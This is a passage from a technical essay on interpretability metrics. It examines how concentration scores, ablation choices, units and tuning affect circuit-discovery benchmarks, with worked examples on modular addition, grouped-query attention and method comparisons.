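| Hoyer | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.46 |
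| Exponential of entropy | 3.4 | 3.4 | 5.1 |
| Participation ratio | 2.4 | 2.4 | 4.3 |

The inert heads raise the Gini coefficient and Hoyer sparsity, which compare the active heads with all available heads. The other three measures do not change. But a top share defined by percentage would change, because the top 25% is two heads out of eight (a share of 0.80) and four heads out of sixteen (a share of 0.94).

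Whether inert units should affect the score depends on how concentration is defined. Hurley and Rickard (2009), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, propose six properties that a sparsity measure should have. "Babies" requires that adding zeros to the list raises the score. "Cloning" requires that appending an exact copy of the list leaves the score unchanged. The Gini coefficient has both properties. Hoyer sparsity has only the first, since cloning the eight heads lowers it from 0.70 to 0.60. The participation ratio has neither, because adding zeros doesn't change it and cloning the list doubles it.

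The participation ratio is a suitable measure of localisation when the claim is that two or three heads hold most of the effect, because it estimates that number of heads. The Gini coefficient is a relative measure of how unequally the effect is spread across all the heads. When two models have different numbers of heads, their Gini coefficients may therefore differ only because of inert heads.

Splitting the largest head in two changes every measure in the table. The cloning property doesn't prevent this because it applies only to copying the whole list. No formula that uses only the list can correct for a split, since the two halves appear in it just as two unrelated heads with effects of 0.30 would. The researcher has to justify the choice of units separately. The same problem affects any count of nodes or edges, including circuit size.

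### What the numbers measure

The list can hold weights, activations, attribution scores or measured ablation effects. Only ablation effects come from intervening on the model. Attribution scores such as EAP estimate those effects, so errors in the estimate affect the concentration score. Weights show what a unit could contribute, and activations show how strongly it responds to an input, but neither shows that the output depends on the unit.

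Some components have negative effects, such as the negative name movers in GPT-2 small. Suppose three heads have effects of 0.9, 0.4 and −0.3. The effects add up to 1, so the top-2 share would be 1.3. Taking absolute values first gives 0.81, but then the score doesn't distinguish heads that support the answer from heads that oppose it.

Squaring the numbers also changes the result. *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (Jin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) measures "top-k energy", the share of the summed squares held by the largest k% of coordinates. Squaring the effects of the eight heads would raise their top-2 share from 0.80 to 0.97. Even for pure noise, drawn from a normal distribution, squaring raises the Gini coefficient from about 0.41 for the absolute values to about 0.64.

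Jin and colleagues applied the measure to the final layer's activation vector at the last token of the prompt. In Qwen2.5-7B, this vector became more concentrated as mathematics problems became harder, and similar trends appeared for longer contexts and for questions with more wrong options. Top-k energy, Hoyer sparsity and effective rank gave consistent results, so the trend is less likely to depend on one formula. However, all three describe the same vectors, and none tests whether the model uses the coordinates with the largest values.

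Weights allow a similar analysis without prompts. When an SAE feature is active, it adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, and multiplying that vector by the model's final matrix gives one score for each token in the vocabulary. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) compared 23 ways of summarising such scores, including entropy, top-k share and Gini. Its Gini formula covers only the k highest-scoring tokens, so it can score a concentrated feature lower than a diffuse one. If a feature gives ten tokens a score of 5 and the other 990 a score of 0, the Gini coefficient is 0.99 over the whole vocabulary and 0 over the top ten.

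In their main experiments, Liu and Deng used the entropy of the top 100 tokens and two measures of how similar the top ten tokens are. A feature counts as semantic if it passes a cut-off on all three. The distributions have no natural break, so the proportion of semantic features depends on the cut-offs. In Gemma-2-9B, this proportion averages 50.5% across layers with the loosest cut-offs they tried and 10.0% with the strictest. The trend across layers was much more stable than these percentages.

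They then removed single features from a running model. Removing a semantic feature changed the logit of its top token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer, compared with 0.13 or less for a non-semantic feature active at the same position. This supports a link between the weights and the output, but the comparison favours the semantic features because it measures both removals on the semantic feature's top token and uses the prompt on which that feature is most active. The paired features have vectors of similar length, but their activations may differ in size. Changes in the whole next-token distribution, which don't depend on the choice of token, were also much larger for the semantic features.

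### Concentration depends on the basis

A vector's coordinates depend on the axes used to describe it. The vector (3, 4) has 36% of its energy on the first axis and 64% on the second. Rotating the first axis to point along the vector changes the coordinates to (5, 0), which puts all the energy on that axis. Since some set of axes makes any single vector look perfectly concentrated, a high score means little when the researcher chose the axes to maximise it. The researcher should have a separate reason for choosing them, such as a theory of the task or a nonlinearity that acts on each neuron separately.

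Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper*, took axes from the final matrix and ordered them by how much the token vectors vary along them. They computed concept directions in two ways. Directions computed from activations, which they tested in 17 models, had most of their energy on the low-variance axes. Directions computed as differences between the matching rows of the final matrix, which they tested in only four models, had more of it on the high-variance axes. The result therefore depends on how the concept's direction is computed as well as on the axes.

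The "Gini deviation" score measures the signed area between the cumulative energy and an even spread. Unlike the Gini coefficient, it keeps the axes in order of variance instead of sorting them by energy. A negative value means the energy is on low-variance axes, whether it is spread over few of them or many. The average for concepts was −0.28, but random directions also scored between −0.16 and −0.28. Concepts were further towards the low-variance end than matched random directions in 13 of the 17 models.

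### Modular addition and the causal check

Modular addition provides a natural choice of axes. The model receives two numbers and predicts their sum modulo a prime such as 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a small transformer does this. It represents each number a by the waves cos(2πka/113) and sin(2πka/113) for a few values of k, the key frequencies. Trigonometric identities turn the waves for a and b into waves for a + b, and the logit of a candidate answer c is then roughly

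logit(c) ≈ Σₖ Aₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

where Aₖ is the strength of frequency k. For the correct answer every cosine equals 1. For a wrong answer, the cosines take different values and partly cancel.

The embedding matrix, which turns tokens into vectors, has one row for each number. To compute the concentration score, a researcher applies a Fourier transform down the rows, takes the length of the resulting vector at each frequency, and calculates the Gini coefficient of these lengths. A high score means a few frequencies account for most of the embedding.

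Nanda and colleagues combined this with two causal measures, both based on removing frequencies from the logits:

- restricted loss, the prediction error when only the key frequencies remain
- excluded loss, the error on the training data when only the key frequencies are gone

Restricted loss tests whether the key frequencies are sufficient, as faithfulness does for a circuit, and excluded loss tests whether they are necessary. In the trained model, removing the key frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing the other 95% of frequencies slightly improved it.

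The two losses also distinguish stages of training that accuracy doesn't show. These models exhibit grokking, meaning they first memorise the training examples and only much later succeed on new ones. Stanford LDR's *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), a set of slides on the work, describes three phases. During memorisation, excluded loss falls along with training loss, so the model is not relying on the key frequencies. During circuit formation, excluded loss rises and restricted loss starts to fall, well before the model succeeds on new examples. During cleanup, restricted loss keeps falling and test loss drops suddenly.

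This is much stronger evidence than a Gini coefficient alone, but the Gini coefficient describes the embedding, while the losses are measured after removing frequencies from the output. Connecting the two requires the rest of the analysis, which shows that the model carries each frequency through to the logits.

The key frequencies also need checking in each model. *Nonconformal Distortion and Local Orientation Reversal in the Fourier Circuit* (2026) selects the five strongest embedding frequencies separately in each of six training runs. It compares the key frequencies with 20 random planes of matched size and one non-key frequency in its main model.

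The same approach worked less well for subtraction. In *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024) found that restricted loss was significantly worse than the full model's loss, and that removing some frequencies outside the key set made it worse still. They found no such frequencies for addition. A concentration score can therefore identify the strongest frequencies but miss weaker ones that the model needs.

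Higher concentration also does not always mean a closer match to the correct operation. *Structural Disentanglement in Bilinear MLPs via Architectural Inductive Bias* (2026) measures the entropy of a network's power over pairs of input frequencies. For exact addition modulo 97, the power is spread equally over 97 of the 9,409 pairs, so the exponential of the entropy is 97. A network that used five frequencies equally, as in the formula above, would have power on only ten pairs. It would be more concentrated than exact addition, though it could still rank the right answer first.

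### Multiplication in two bases

Furuta and colleagues reported that transformers trained on multiplication use all the frequencies. Nguyen shows that this result depends on the order of the numbers. Modulo 113, every number from 1 to 112 is a power of 3, and the exponent is its discrete logarithm. For example, 9 is 3² and 27 is 3³. Their product is 243, or 3⁵, which equals 17 modulo 113. Multiplying numbers adds their exponents, so waves should appear when the rows are sorted by exponent.

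Nguyen trained a one-layer transformer on multiplication and applied the Fourier transform to the same embedding in both orders:

| Measure | Numerical order | Exponent order |
|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient | 0.071 | 0.579 |
| Effective number of frequencies | 52.7 | 4.1 |
| Neurons with over 85% of energy at one frequency | 0 of 512 | 496 of 512 |

The weights are identical in both columns. Their energy is spread almost evenly over the 56 frequencies when they are in numerical order, but four frequencies dominate when they are in exponent order. The structure of multiplication determines the exponent order, which justifies this basis independently of the score. Nguyen also found sparse spectra for ten primes, and the mechanism recurred in about 80% of random seeds.

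The evidence for the algorithm comes from patterns in the weights and activations. Nguyen does not measure how the loss changes after removing the four frequencies or keeping only those four. Restricted and excluded loss in the exponent basis would directly test whether the model depends on these frequencies.

### Random and shuffled weights

Weight decay could also produce a high Gini coefficient, because it pulls weights towards zero and might leave a few large ones whatever the task. Zhang and colleagues tested this in a 48-layer transformer trained on arithmetic modulo 97. The Gini coefficient rose sharply around the time of grokking even without weight decay, but stronger decay led to higher values. So the timing of the rise is more informative than the size of the score.

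The trained embedding was compared with random normal weights, fixed random Fourier features, and a shuffled copy of itself. It scored more than three times as high as the random features. Shuffling its individual weights reduced the score to the random level. Since shuffling changes only the positions of the values, the high score comes from how the weights are arranged, not from a few unusually large values.

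They report a Gini coefficient near zero for random weights, but their formula, which uses the power of each Fourier coefficient separately, would give about 0.5, because the power of a random coefficient follows an exponential distribution, whose Gini coefficient is 0.5. Summing the power at each number frequency over the 512 embedding dimensions first would give about 0.02. A trained model's score of 0.6 would be far above a baseline of 0.02 but only slightly above one of 0.5.

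The formula also applies a Fourier transform across the embedding dimensions, which have no natural order. Reordering them consistently throughout the model would leave its predictions unchanged but could change the score. Taking the length of the vector at each number frequency, as Nanda and colleagues do, avoids this problem.

Shuffling all the weights is also a crude control, because it destroys every kind of structure at once. Permuting whole rows would change only which number each vector belongs to. Nguyen's two columns differ only in row order, so they amount to such a test, and the score fell from 0.579 to 0.071. Neither kind of shuffling can replace restricted and excluded loss, because the weights may have a specific arrangement that the output does not depend on.

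### Sparse probing and split features

For SAE features, also known as latents, concentration often means how few of them are enough to recognise a property of the text. A sparse probe is a classifier that can use only k latents. The researcher selects the latents on one set of examples and measures the probe's accuracy on another. If a probe using one latent is nearly as accurate as a probe using all of them, information about the property is highly concentrated.

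Suppose the test set has 100 French and 100 English sentences, and one latent is active on every French sentence and no English one. A probe that uses only that latent is 100% accurate. A larger SAE may split the feature into one latent for French news and another for French conversation, each active on 50 of the French sentences. The best single-latent probe then classifies 50 French and 100 English sentences correctly, which is 75% accuracy. If the feature splits into four equal parts, accuracy falls to 62.5%.

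| Latents for French | Accuracy with 1 latent | With 2 | With 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 62.5% | 75% | 100% |

The information is the same in every row. As with split heads, splitting a feature across latents can put larger SAEs at a disadvantage in comparisons at k = 1. Reporting accuracy over a range of k shows whether a low score comes from splitting or from missing information. A probe shows only that a latent predicts the property. To test whether the model uses it, researchers need to ablate the latents, removing all parts of a split feature together.

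### Does grouped-query attention concentrate circuits?

Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, claims that grouped-query attention concentrates circuits in larger models into one or two heads. The choice of units is central to this claim. In standard multi-head attention, every head has its own queries, keys and values. The queries and keys determine where the head attends, and the values determine what it copies. In grouped-query attention, several query heads share one set of keys and values, known as a KV head, which saves memory.

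The study compares three Pythia models, which use standard attention, with three Qwen2.5 models, which use grouped-query attention. The tasks are IOI, induction on random repeated tokens, and recall of simple facts. The main score is the number of heads one must ablate, starting with the most important, to cause 80% of the possible damage. The fact-recall column uses facts that every model in the family recalls correctly.

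| Model | IOI | Induction | Fact recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | over 20 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 |

The score uses joint ablations, so it is better evidence of dependence than a Gini coefficient of single-head effects. The results only partly support "one or two heads", since two of the Qwen models needed six ablations for induction. The text also gives eight ablations for fact recall in Qwen2.5-0.5B, but the results table gives one. Pythia-160M showed no ability at induction, so its induction score is not evidence of a spread-out circuit.

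The larger problem is that a head is a different unit in each family. Ablating one KV head disrupts every query head that shares it, six in Qwen2.5-1.5B and seven in the other two Qwen models. The five top-ranked IOI heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B all share one KV head, so they are not five separate findings. Counted in query heads, the IOI ablations affected 7, 6 and 7 heads in the Qwen models, compared with 5, 2 and 3 in the Pythia models. Qwen's apparent advantage on IOI therefore disappears, although the gap in fact recall remains large. Only one of the six or seven query heads may matter, but testing that would require ablating their outputs separately.

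The top-ranked heads may also not be specific to one task. In both Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, those for IOI and for fact recall belong to the same KV head in the first layer. If many tasks need this KV head, removing it would cause broad damage without locating a circuit for either task. Venkatesh found that ablating a random head from the middle layers did no harm on IOI, so the effect isn't common to all ablations, but ablating the first layer could still cause general damage. Measuring the effect on unrelated tasks, as the net score does, would help to distinguish general damage from the loss of a task-specific circuit.

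Venkatesh acknowledges that the families also differ in training data, tokenizer and training recipe. The fact-recall prompts had different formats too. A fair test would be to train matched models with and without grouped queries, then ablate individual query heads in both.

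## How a metric can favour the method it was built to test

Venkatesh's comparison counted KV heads, a unit that happened to suit one family of models. Comparisons between methods for finding circuits can be skewed in a similar way. Every method fixes an objective, an ablation and a unit before it ranks any components, and so does every score. If both fix them in the same way they will tend to agree, even where the choice is a poor one. Agreement of this kind has five common sources:

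| Source of agreement | How it shows | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Shared objective | The method leads on the measure it was trained on and falls back on others | Retrain with another objective, or add a measure that no method optimised |
| Shared ablation | Circuits found with one replacement value win when the score uses that value too | Score every circuit under every ablation |
| Shared reference circuit | The score counts real edges as errors if the reference lacks them | Ablate the edges on which method and reference disagree |
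| Shared units | Methods that use the score's own unit win at most circuit sizes | Compare methods within one unit |
| Choices made after seeing results | The new method had many settings to choose from and the baselines had one | Fix the setting, then score it on new tasks |

### Two methods trained in opposite directions

Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, train a ranking of components by gradient descent. At each step their method, MAttr, draws a random circuit size k and gives every component a weight α between 0 and 1, with higher weights for higher-ranked components and a total of k. Each component then outputs

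α × (its normal value) + (1 − α) × (its value on the counterpart prompt)

and the ranking shifts in whatever direction raises the logit difference. Components low in the ranking are mostly replaced, so MAttr learns by ablating everything outside the circuit. Faithfulness uses the same intervention.

The training objective matches CPR even more closely. Because every size k is equally likely, training maximises the logit difference averaged over all circuit sizes. CPR also averages faithfulness over circuit sizes, and faithfulness only rescales the logit difference using two values, m(full) and m(empty), that do not depend on the ranking. The two quantities are therefore nearly the same, except that training includes partial ablations and CPR uses ten fixed sizes.

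JuntaLearner, the method that Vaidyanathan and colleagues propose alongside kill, net and CRS, gives each attention head a trainable number that controls how often the head is drawn. At each step, it draws several sets of heads, replaces their activations with those from the counterpart prompt, and adjusts the numbers to favour the sets whose replacement reduces the logit difference most. The sets shrink during training, from 142 heads to 7 in Llama-3.1-8B, so that effects which appear only when several heads are missing can still influence the ranking. The method maximises m(full) − m(full∖C), which is the numerator of kill.

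The scores below are CRS values from the main comparison, averaged over all 15 pairs of three models and five tasks. "Signed" rankings put heads that oppose the answer last, while the others rank heads by the size of their effect, regardless of direction.

| Method | Intervention behind the ranking | Kill | Faithfulness | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, tuned | Ablates sets of heads | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
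| JuntaLearner, default | Ablates sets of heads | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Exact patching, signed | Ablates one head at a time | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Exact patching | Ablates one head at a time | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| EAP, signed | Estimates single ablations | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| EAP | Estimates single ablations | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| EAP-IG, signed | Estimates single ablations | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
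| EAP-IG | Estimates single ablations | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| MAttr | Ablates everything else | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.36 |

MAttr almost matches the default JuntaLearner on faithfulness but is 0.10 behind on kill and 0.12 behind on net. It scores better on faithfulness in eight of the 15 pairs, while JuntaLearner scores better on kill in 12 and on net in 13. Vaidyanathan and colleagues attribute this to the training objectives. MAttr patches the circuit's complement, as faithfulness does, and JuntaLearner patches the circuit, as kill does.

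The near-tie with signed exact patching makes the results harder to interpret, because exact patching involves no training. But it does use the same intervention as kill. The kill score of a one-head circuit is that head's individual effect divided by a constant, so the top head under exact patching has the highest possible kill score at size 1 on the prompts used for the ranking. Kill was measured for circuits of 1 to 25 heads, and the logarithmic weights of CRS give size 1 about a fifth of the total. Some of JuntaLearner's lead over MAttr on kill may therefore come from ablating the circuit, which exact patching also does, rather than from its search over sets. However, training with shrinking sets scored better than training on single heads throughout, and on Llama-3.1-8B the default beat all the attribution baselines on every metric when the five tasks were pooled.

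The table also shows that JuntaLearner's lead depends on the form of the baseline. On kill, the default JuntaLearner leads exact patching by 0.09 when patching is ranked by magnitude, but by only 0.01 when the signed version is used. Reporting only the magnitude version would have made the result look much more impressive. JuntaLearner's speed advantage on Llama doesn't depend on these choices. It took 14 to 16 minutes on the slowest task, while exact patching took 97, although exact patching was faster on the two smaller models.

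### The same circuits under CPR and CMD

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also ran JuntaLearner without tuning on the benchmark of Mueller and colleagues, once for each of 12 model-task pairs. They compared the results with the circuits that MAttr's developers had released.

| Measure | JuntaLearner | MAttr |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, CPR | Lower | Higher |
| Faithfulness, average CMD (0 is best) | 0.24 | 0.92 |
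| Faithfulness, CRS | Lower | Higher |
| Kill, on all three summaries | Higher | Lower |
| Net, on all three summaries | Higher | Lower |

The opposite results on CPR and CMD are largely the same fact counted twice. Let A be the area under the faithfulness curve with every value above 1 cut down to 1, and let O be the area above 1. Then

CPR = A + O

CMD = 1 − A + O

Overshoot therefore adds the same amount to both. Most of MAttr's lead on CPR comes from O, but its lead on CRS cannot come from O, because CRS also caps faithfulness at 1. So on this benchmark MAttr does recover the behaviour with smaller circuits.

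Overshoot can be very large. A circuit that matched the model at every size would have a CPR of 1, but on the benchmark's public leaderboard, which uses edges, MAttr averages 5.6 and the runner-up 1.95. Arora and colleagues call this a flaw of CPR, even though they lead on it. They also object to the weight CPR gives to large circuits.

They therefore add a measure called compactness, which is the share of prompts on which the circuit still gives the right answer a higher logit than the counterpart's answer, averaged over circuit sizes on a logarithmic scale. A new metric introduced alongside a new method deserves suspicion, but this one does not simply confirm MAttr's lead, since integrated gradients did slightly better on it for some units. When they changed the distribution of k so that small circuits came up more often in training, MAttr overtook integrated gradients on compactness but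 lost some CPR. They left the rest of the algorithm unchanged, so this is direct evidence that the training objective influences which metric the method does well on.

A similar experiment on JuntaLearner gave a different result. Some versions were also trained to restore the behaviour in a corrupted run, which is closer to what faithfulness measures, but they were no more faithful than versions trained on necessity alone. So a shared objective does not fully explain how the two methods differ. Vaidyanathan and colleagues did not try training on sufficiency alone. A cleaner test would train both algorithms under both objectives and score all four combinations.

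The choice of summary score affects the result even on their own tasks. When CPR replaced CRS and kill, faithfulness and net were summed over the 15 pairs, the tuned JuntaLearner scored 41.1 and MAttr 41.2.

### When CMD penalises a correct answer

CMD can also be biased against a method that identifies the right components. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) raise this objection in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*. They developed GIM, a version of EAP with altered gradients that account for components compensating for one another. They would benefit if CMD were discounted, because GIM leads on CPR (an average of 2.13, against 1.56 for EAP-IG) but is only comparable to EAP-IG on CMD. The objection can be checked without relying on their results.

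To build circuits for CMD, the benchmark ranks components by the absolute value of their scores. A component that strongly opposes the right answer therefore enters the circuit early, and faithfulness drops. Take a hypothetical model with four heads whose effects add up: P contributes 1.0, N contributes −0.8, Q contributes 0.5 and R contributes 0.3. The total is 1.0, so these numbers are also shares of the full logit difference. Suppose one method estimates all four effects correctly and another wrongly gives N an effect of −0.4. With equally spaced circuit sizes and the trapezoidal rule, the scores are:

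| Ranking | Order | Faithfulness with 1, 2, 3 and 4 heads | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct effects, by absolute value | P, N, Q, R | 1.0, 0.2, 0.7, 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| N underestimated, by absolute value | P, Q, N, R | 1.0, 1.5, 0.7, 1.0 | 0.93 | 0.33 |
| Correct effects, signed | P, Q, R, N | 1.0, 1.5, 1.8, 1.0 | 1.20 | 0.45 |

The method with the wrong estimate gets the best CMD because it places N later, which lets Q and N partly offset each other. CMD is still a reasonable measure of how closely a circuit of a given size reproduces the model, which is what it was designed for. A circuit of P and N alone does behave differently from the full model. But CMD will mislead a researcher who uses it to judge whether the method identified the components correctly. The researcher can settle a dispute about N by ablating N alone. If the logit difference rises, N opposes the answer,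 regardless of how including N affects CMD.

CPR uses signed scores and CMD uses absolute ones, so a method's two results can also describe different circuits. For exact edge patching on IOI in GPT-2 small, Mueller and colleagues report a CMD of 0.02, and Edin and colleagues list a CPR of 2.30 in their comparison. No single series of circuits could have both, because if faithfulness averages 2.30 (the CPR), its average distance from 1 (the CMD) is at least 1.30.

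In the same comparison, a mask-learning method called Uniform Gradient Sampling (UGS) has a CPR of 0.97, against 1.85 for EAP-IG, and both have a CMD of 0.03. UGS trains its masks to keep the circuit's output close to the model's. A circuit that achieves this has a faithfulness of about 1 at most sizes, so its CPR cannot be much higher than 1. Mueller and colleagues call this result unsurprising, given the objective.

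### The ablation used to find the circuit

EAP uses replacement values in its estimates, and the benchmark uses them in its tests. The benchmark always takes these values from counterpart prompts. Mueller and colleagues ran EAP with counterpart values and with mean values, and the counterpart version had the lower CMD in all 11 comparisons. On IOI in GPT-2 small, CMD was 0.03 with counterpart values and 0.29 with mean values. They had expected the counterpart version to score better, partly because it finds circuits under conditions closer to those of the test.

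They trained one of their models to contain a known IOI circuit. This allows a check that doesn't depend on ablation: how often a method ranks an edge from the circuit above an edge from outside it. The mean version scored slightly higher than the counterpart version, at 0.78 against 0.73. The difference is small and comes from a single model, but it doesn't support the idea that counterpart values find the right edges more reliably. Exact edge patching had the best CMD of any method on IOI in GPT-2 small, yet it scored only 0.28 on the known circuit, below the 0.44 of random rankings. They suggest that testing edges one at a time may poorly predict the effect of ablating many together, and that the method may also have done worse because its long running time limited it to fewer examples.

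A metric can also count against a method trained with a different kind of ablation. JuntaLearner has an option to hold later components at their original values during training, the procedure that moved GPT-2's name movers above their backups. But kill, net and faithfulness let later components respond freely. With the option fully on, all three scores fell in GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B. In Qwen3-1.7B, net improved while kill and faithfulness fell. The option is off by default for all three models. If the name movers are the primary heads, a ranking that puts them first could score worse on kill, because removing them has little effect when the backups can respond.

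This kind of bias is visible in a grid whose rows are the ablations used to find circuits and whose columns are the ablations used to score them. If the best result in every column comes from the row with the same ablation, a comparison within one column reflects the match between ablations more than the quality of the methods.

### Circuits found by hand as the right answer

Early automatic methods for finding circuits had no standard benchmark, so researchers compared their output with circuits that people had already worked out. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy et al., 2023), which introduced ACDC, used such circuits as the correct answer and measured how many of their edges ACDC recovered and how many other edges it included. In one task, GPT-2 small had to complete a range of years with an end year later than the start. ACDC kept 68 of about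 32,000 edges, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand.

This is good evidence that a program can repeat much of a slow manual analysis, but weaker evidence that the edges are right. The manual analyses also relied on patching and on differences in the output, so a backup component that stays inactive under those tests could be missing from both circuits, and its absence would count as agreement. The metric can also penalise correct edges. Suppose a behaviour uses 30 edges and researchers have found 20 of them. A method that returns all 30 has a precision of 67%, while one that returns only the known 20 scores 100%.

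The IOI circuit shows that leaving edges out of a reference circuit can matter. Miller and colleagues' edge-level test implied that some edges outside the IOI circuit lower the logit difference, but a method that included them would have scored lower against that circuit. Ablating only these edges, in the circuit and in the full model, would show whether they affect the behaviour.

### Measures borrowed from circuit discovery

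Brain-inspired modular training (BIMT) is a training method meant to make networks easier to interpret. It assigns each neuron a position in space, penalises longer connections more, and sometimes swaps neurons to shorten their connections. In *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani (2024) tested whether BIMT also helps with finding circuits. The test used a small network that classifies handwritten digits, not a transformer.

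Nainani used a gap in logits both to select the neurons in a circuit and to grade the circuit. To find a circuit for detecting circles, Nainani patched activations from images of an 8 into runs on images of a 3, did the same with 6 and 5, and kept the neurons in each layer that brought the logits closest to those of the original run. Conmy and colleagues had asked whether a circuit reproduces what the network does and whether it leaves out irrelevant parts. Nainani measured the first by the gap between the circuit's logits and the network's, and the second by the number of connections.

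| Training | Logit gap, circles | Circuit sparsity, circles | Logit gap, straight lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIMT | 1.27 | 98.6% | 1.33 |
| Penalty on weights only | 2.34 | 95.5% | 1.38 |
| No penalty | 8.94 | 86.4% | 7.12 |

All five training methods in the study, including two not shown here, went through the same selection and grading, so that overlap alone does not favour BIMT. The sparsity score does favour it, because BIMT removes connections during training, before the search for a circuit, and Nainani notes that already sparse networks produce sparser circuits.

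Dividing a circuit's size by the number of connections that survive training, instead of the number the network has room for, can reverse which of two networks looks more localised. Imagine two networks with room for 10,000 connections each. One keeps 500 after training and its circuit uses 150. The other keeps all 10,000 and its circuit uses 1,400. The first circuit is 98.5% sparse and the second 86%, but the first uses 30% of its network's surviving connections and the second only 14%. Relative to the connections each network kept, the behaviour is more localised in the second. The same question of what to divide by arises for transformers trained to have few nonzero weights.

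The logit gap has a different problem, because penalising weights tends to make logits smaller, which would shrink the gap even if the circuit were no closer to its network in relative terms. Dividing by the full network's logit difference, as faithfulness does, would allow for this. The circuits' accuracies, 97.0% for BIMT and 96.1% for the network with only a weight penalty, were much closer than their logit gaps. For straight lines, the logit gaps of these two networks were well within each other's 95% intervals. BIMT also had the fastest circuit discovery, but its lead was small for circles, at 93.8 seconds against 95.4 for the network with no penalty. The study therefore supports a clear benefit from sparse training in general, but a less certain one from the spatial part of BIMT.

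### Units that suit the score

Mueller and colleagues attribute the poor results of node circuits to their rule that a node counts as all of its outgoing edges. On IOI in GPT-2 small, node-level attribution patching had a CMD of 0.38, compared with 0.03 for the edge-level version. The gap is a reason to prefer edges when the aim is a sparse graph, but it doesn't show that the node scores were inaccurate. Arora and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing methods separately for each type of unit, and extend the comparison to neurons, SAE features, and neurons together with heads.

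A method can also construct its own units to fit the score. Besides circuits, the benchmark tests whether a method can locate a variable inside a vector, such as the answer to a multiple-choice question. Researchers swap the values at the variable's supposed location between two prompts and count how often the output changes as predicted. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns directions in the vector by maximising this same accuracy. It has far more freedom to fit the measure than methods that use SAE features or ordinary dimensions, where the units are fixed in advance and training only selects among them.

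Mueller and colleagues conclude that DAS performs best overall. For the answer variable on easy science questions in Gemma-2-2B, it averaged 88% across layers, against 82% for ordinary dimensions and 70% for SAE features. But in the best layer for each, ordinary dimensions reached 99% and DAS 94%. So a method can optimise the scoring measure directly and still score lower than another method on one summary of it. Comparing DAS with directions learned for a different purpose, or testing its directions on a different kind of intervention, would help to show whether it has found a real variable or only fits the test well.

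### Settings chosen after the scores

For the tuned version of JuntaLearner, Vaidyanathan and colleagues selected a configuration separately for each model, task and metric. In each case, they chose the one with the highest CRS on that metric from 24 to 76 candidates, then reported that CRS. Exact patching has almost nothing to tune, and MAttr used its published recipe.

Picking the highest score inflates the result even when no configuration is better than another. If 30 equally good configurations varied randomly with a standard deviation of 0.02, the best would score about 0.04 above average. The tuned version beat the default by 0.02 on kill and faithfulness and by 0.06 on net. Averaging repeated runs reduces the random variation, so some of this gain may be real, but the table doesn't show how much. The default is a fairer comparison, though its settings were also selected on the same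 five tasks.

The run on Mueller and colleagues' benchmark is cleaner because the only choice made using the benchmark's data was the training objective, which was based on pilot runs on the validation prompts for IOI in GPT-2 small. But the evidence is thinner in other ways, because each pair had only one training run and some tasks had as few as 17 pairs of prompts for kill and net.

Tuning a method's settings can bias a comparison that reuses the tuning data. GIM recomputes attention at a higher temperature, which spreads the weights more evenly, before it takes the gradients. Edin and colleagues set the temperature to 2 after looking at results for Gemma-2-2B on two text-classification datasets. They reused both datasets when comparing methods for scoring input words, so that comparison partly tests GIM on its tuning data. The circuit benchmark uses other tasks, so the temperature cannot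 have been fitted to the tasks on which GIM leads in CPR.

A familiar task can also favour a method. Researchers have developed so many methods on indirect object identification (IOI) that a new one may inherit choices that work well on that task. Mueller and colleagues warn about this, and they included two multiple-choice tasks in their benchmark because hardly anyone had studied them mechanistically.

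### What held-out prompts can correct

Arora and colleagues make a good case for training on the measure of interest, drawing on a theoretical paper by Bilodeau and colleagues. That paper proved that attribution methods satisfying two common axioms can do no better than guessing at how a model responds to local changes, and called instead for "a method that directly optimizes the task". If a researcher wants the smallest set of heads that keeps IOI working, it is sensible to train for that, and a method that does it well should score best. An objection is justified only if the score includes something the researcher does not want.

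Held-out prompts guard against a different problem, that a flexible method might learn which heads happen to matter for the names in its training prompts. The IOI prompts in Mueller and colleagues' private test set contain names and objects absent from the public data. MAttr's lead of 5.6 to 1.95 comes from the private sets, so it is unlikely to reflect memorised prompts.

To see what remains, write the score of circuit C on prompt x as

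s(C, x) = p(C, x) + b(C, x)

where p is the property the researcher wants and b is anything else that raises the score. Training increases the average of s over the training prompts. The held-out score estimates the average of s over new prompts, and the difference between the two averages measures overfitting. But b is part of both averages. If a circuit gains by leaving out heads that oppose the answer, it will usually do so on new prompts as well.

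Suppose a researcher wants a circuit that matches the model, which would give a faithfulness of 1, but the circuit scores 1.80 on the training prompts and 1.75 on new ones. Overfitting accounts for 0.05 of the excess. The other 0.75 remains on new prompts, and collecting more of them would only measure it more precisely. To remove it, the researcher needs a different measure, such as one capped at 1 or one based on another intervention.

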